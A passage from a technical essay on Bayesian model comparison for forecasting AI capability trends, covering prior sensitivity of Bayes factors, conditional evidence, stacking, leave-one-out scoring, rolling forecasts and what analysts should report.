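They then simulated data in which the size of the effect differed between people, but fitted models that ignored those differences. The average probability of an effect rose to 58.6%. The equivalent for a capability trend is to simulate errors that the AI models share because they all attempt the same tasks, and then fit a statistical model that treats the errors as independent. With r = 10, the comparison would favour curvature in 3% of straight trends if the standard error of q were 0.2, as stated, but in 15% if it were actually 0.3.

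A major limitation of simulation is that it draws its curves from the prior under test. The table shows how often the Bayes factor favours the true form in the curvature example.

| r | Trend is straight | Trend is curved, q drawn from the prior | Trend is curved, q fixed at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 40% | 91% |
| 10 | 97% | 83% | 63% |
| 100 | 99.8% | 98% | 30% |

The absurdly wide prior fails to detect a curvature of 0.5, which a forecaster might need to detect, 70% of the time. It still scores best of the three in the first two columns because the curvatures it generates are too large for any method to miss. The analyst should therefore run a second set of simulations with parameter values chosen for their practical importance.

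### Removing the newest or oldest points

In a trend fit, the points at the ends have the most influence on curvature. With 15 models spread evenly over 2.75 years, doubling the newest model's horizon raises q by about 0.2. A factor of two is within METR's usual error bars for a single model, so an error in one measurement can create or hide a bend.

Refitting without the newest few points, and then without the oldest few, shows whether the result depends on them. But removing points also removes information, and the analyst should allow for this before suspecting the points themselves. Suppose the curvature example has 30 evenly spaced points and dropping the last three raises the standard error from 0.2 to 0.26. Even if the estimate stays at exactly 0.5, the Bayes factor with τ = 2 falls from 2.2 to 0.8, so the comparison now favours the other form although nothing is wrong with the three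 points.

It is better to look at the estimate. By chance alone, it should move by a typical amount of

$$\sqrt{0.26^2 - 0.20^2} \approx 0.17.$$

A shift of more than twice that is a bad sign. So is an estimate that drifts steadily as the analyst removes old models one at a time, which suggests that the form is wrong for the early record. METR's doubling time behaves this way, and is much shorter when the record starts in 2024 than when it starts in 2019.

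Dropping points one at a time misses errors that several points share. It helps to drop whole groups too, such as all the models measured on one task suite or all those scoring close to its upper limit.

### Conditional evidence

All these checks can leave the analyst with a Bayes factor that depends on a width nobody can pin down. One response is to let part of the data narrow the prior and to score the forms only on the rest. Lotfi and colleagues do this by dropping the earliest of the successive predictions that make up the evidence:

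$$Z_M(y_{m},\dots,y_n \mid y_1,\dots,y_{m-1}) = \frac{Z_M(y_1,\dots,y_n)}{Z_M(y_1,\dots,y_{m-1})}.$$

This is the conditional marginal likelihood, or conditional evidence. In the curvature example, suppose the data split into two equally informative halves that both give q = 0.5, each with a standard error of 0.28.

| r | Bayes factor, all data | First half only | Second half, given the first |
|---|---|---|---|
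| 1 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 0.65 | 3.4 |
| 30 | 0.76 | 0.22 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 0.23 | 0.067 | 3.4 |

From r = 3 upwards, the conditional Bayes factor hardly changes, because the width of the prior divides the evidence from the first half of the data and from all the data by the same factor, and so cancels. When the full and conditional results disagree as much as they do at r = 100, the analyst knows that the prior determined the result of the full comparison.

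However, the result now depends on how the data are split. Suppose instead that one half gives a curvature of 0.2 and the other 0.8. They differ by an unremarkable 1.5 standard errors, and together they still give 0.5. If the half with 0.2 is used to set the prior, the conditional Bayes factor for curvature is about 12. If the half with 0.8 is used, it is 0.3. In the first case, the remaining data show more curvature than the curved form predicts, but that form still predicts them better than one with no curvature. In the second, they show so much less curvature than expected that the form with no curvature predicts them better.

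For a trend, the obvious split is by date. The first half of a record constrains the curvature poorly, with a standard error about 5.7 times that of the whole, but updating a wide prior on it is enough to make the Bayes factor much less sensitive to the prior's width. If the early half also gives 0.5, the conditional Bayes factor is 4.1 at r = 10 and 3.6 at r = 100.

Conditional evidence also penalises bad priors too little. An analyst who sets τ = 20 makes an absurd claim about growth, and dropping the early predictions removes the penalty for it. Lotfi and colleagues add that tuning a model with conditional evidence can still overfit, because the tuning fits the held-out points.

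Two older methods take a similar approach. Berger and Pericchi proposed the *intrinsic Bayes factor* in 1996 for flat priors of infinite width. It trains on the fewest points that turn such a prior into a proper distribution (three for a curved trend) and averages the result over many choices of those points. The type of average can matter. In the split with estimates of 0.2 and 0.8, the arithmetic mean of the two orders is about 6.4 and the geometric mean is about 1.9.

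The *fractional Bayes factor*, which O'Hagan proposed in 1995, avoids choosing points by raising the whole likelihood to a power b and treating that as the training data. With an infinitely wide prior on q, it equals

$$B_b = \sqrt{b}\;\exp\!\left[\frac{z^2}{2}(1-b)\right],$$

where z is again 2.5. Comparing this with the ordinary formula shows that it is exactly the Bayes factor for a normal prior with r = √(1/b − 1). Training on half of the data is the same as setting r = 1, and training on a tenth is the same as r = 3. The fractional method therefore still has a prior width, hidden in b. It does keep that width within bounds. With 30 points, b can't sensibly be below 3/30, and for any b between that and one half the Bayes factor is between 3.4 and 5.5.

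### Leave-one-out scores, stacking and rolling forecasts

Leave-one-out scoring goes further by predicting each point from all the others. For the curvature example with 30 points, a rough calculation gives the curved form an advantage of 2.1 in log score, with a standard error of about 2.5. The result is practically the same at r = 10 and r = 100. It is also inconclusive, which is reasonable because the curvature estimate is 2.5 standard errors from zero.

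*A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) describes a theorem by Fong and Holmes that connects this score to the evidence. The log evidence amounts to an average of cross-validation scores over held-out sets of every size, from a single point to the whole dataset. When the whole dataset is held out, the form has to predict it from the prior alone, which the review calls a bit odd as a test of prediction. Most of the disagreement between leave-one-out scores and Bayes factors comes from that end of the range.

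Stacking uses leave-one-out predictions to combine forms instead of ranking them. It looks for weights w_k, positive or zero and adding up to 1, that maximise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sum_k w_k\; p(y_i \mid y_{-i}, M_k),$$

where y₋ᵢ is all the data except point i. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, recommend it because Bayesian model averaging is flawed when none of the candidates is the true process, and surely nobody thinks that AI progress follows any of these equations exactly.

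An invented example shows how model averaging and stacking differ. Of 30 points, form A gives 16 a density of 0.4 and the other 14 a density of 0.1, while form B gives the 16 a density of 0.1 and the 14 a density of 0.4. The likelihood ratio is 4² = 16 in favour of A, so model averaging with even prior odds puts 94% of the weight on A. Stacking puts only 56% on A, because each form predicts about half of the points better than the other does. With 300 points in the same proportions, model averaging would put nearly all the weight on A, while stacking would still put 56% on it.

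Stacking also handles duplicate forms well. Adding a second, nearly identical accelerating form leaves the best mixture unchanged, whereas equal prior probabilities would double the weight on acceleration. But the weights aren't probabilities that a form is true. *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions* (2018) notes that a weighted sum can't reproduce every possible true distribution. If all the forms forecast horizons below 100 hours, so will any mixture of them.

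Neither method tests extrapolation. When the analyst leaves out a model from the middle of the record, its neighbours on both sides show roughly where it must be, and a straight and a curved trend predict almost the same value. A rolling forecast hides everything after some date, fits each form to what came before, scores its predictions for the next year or two, and then moves the date forward. Of all these methods, it is the only one that routinely asks a form to do what the forecaster will ask of it. (The conditional evidence in date order comes close, but each of its predictions reaches only as far as the next model.)

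Held-out forecasts are noisy when the record is short. In the earlier example of 15 models over 2.75 years, with errors of half a doubling, hiding the last year leaves nine or ten models for fitting and five or six for scoring. If the true curvature q is 0.25, the straight and curved forecasts for the end of the record should differ by 0.8 doublings. But the first 21 months determine q only to within about 0.7, so the curved forecast is uncertain by 2.3 doublings, or a factor of five in each direction. Narrowing the prior on q from a standard deviation of 10 to 1 reduces this uncertainty only to 1.9 doublings. Under either prior, the uncertainty is more than twice the expected difference, so the hidden year does little to distinguish the two forms.

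Longer forecasts distinguish the forms better but allow fewer tests. A record that starts in 2019 has room for about three non-overlapping two-year forecasts, and the first would have to rely on one or two models. Overlapping forecasts add less information than the same number of non-overlapping ones, because many of them span the same speed-up in 2024, so each form's score depends mainly on how well it predicted that speed-up.

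### Whether to keep the Bayes factor

Lotfi and colleagues defend the evidence as a measure of how probable the data were under a hypothesis fixed in advance. They give the example of Mercury's orbit, whose irregularities astronomers once explained by an unseen planet, debris or a change to Newton's law. Each of these explanations could have accommodated many other orbits. General relativity allowed practically only the observed orbit, so it has the highest evidence. On this view, sensitivity to the prior is not a defect, because the prior is part of the hypothesis.

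The Bayes factor can also support the simpler form. If the estimated curvature were exactly zero, leave-one-out scoring would favour the straight trend by only about one point however long the record became, whereas the Bayes factor could favour it without limit. Schad and colleagues point out that a 95% interval that excludes zero doesn't measure how much evidence there is for an effect compared with no effect.

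Gelman and colleagues are more sceptical of the evidence. They think that anyone who uses it must be ready to defend every detail of the prior, including details that don't affect the fitted curve. They prefer to judge models by predictions made after fitting. Lotfi and colleagues agree where the aim is to predict new data. A form with a vague prior may predict badly at first but improve quickly and end up with the better predictions, and its evidence will still be low. In some of their experiments with neural networks, higher evidence was even associated with worse performance on new data.

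For capability trends, the sceptics have the better case when the only purpose is to forecast, because the forecaster will use the fitted curve, nobody believes any of the forms is exactly true, and few people can defend a prior on curvature to within a factor of three. The defenders have the better case when the question is whether past growth really changed, provided the conclusion holds across the sweep. At the defended prior widths, the comparison favours curvature by a factor of 3.4 to 5.5, which is worth reporting but far from decisive.

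A Bayes factor alone does not determine what to do. Schad and colleagues describe the threshold of 10 for claiming a discovery as a mere convention, and show how to replace it with the values of the possible outcomes. In their example, which they call arbitrary, a correct claim is worth 1, a false claim −1.5, correctly making no claim 0.5, and wrongly making none −0.5. Claiming the discovery is then the better choice if its probability exceeds 57%, which takes a Bayes factor of only 1.33 when the prior odds are even.

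### What to report

A reader who disagrees with the prior shouldn't have to repeat the whole analysis. If the analyst publishes the posterior draws, the reader can switch from the old prior to a new one with

$$\frac{Z_{\text{new}}}{Z_{\text{old}}} = \text{average of } \frac{g_{\text{new}}(\theta)}{g_{\text{old}}(\theta)} \text{ over the posterior draws}.$$

This works as long as the new prior stays within the range of the old one, because there are no draws for curves that the old prior excluded. It therefore helps to publish draws from a fairly wide prior. For a nested comparison like the curvature example, the estimate and its standard error are enough.

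The analyst should state:

- the equation of every form, its prior probability, and any forms considered but left out
- the data, including each model's release date, error bar and task suite, and the location of t = 0
- the measurement scale, the size of the errors, and whether the fit treats them as independent
- every prior as a density in named coordinates, with its limits, and whether the analyst had already seen the data when choosing it
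- the log evidence of each form, the method used to compute it and its numerical error
- the posterior draws, or the estimate and standard error of any parameter that only one form has
- the Bayes factor as a curve over prior widths, with the point where the winner changes
- the forecast from each form separately, as well as any average
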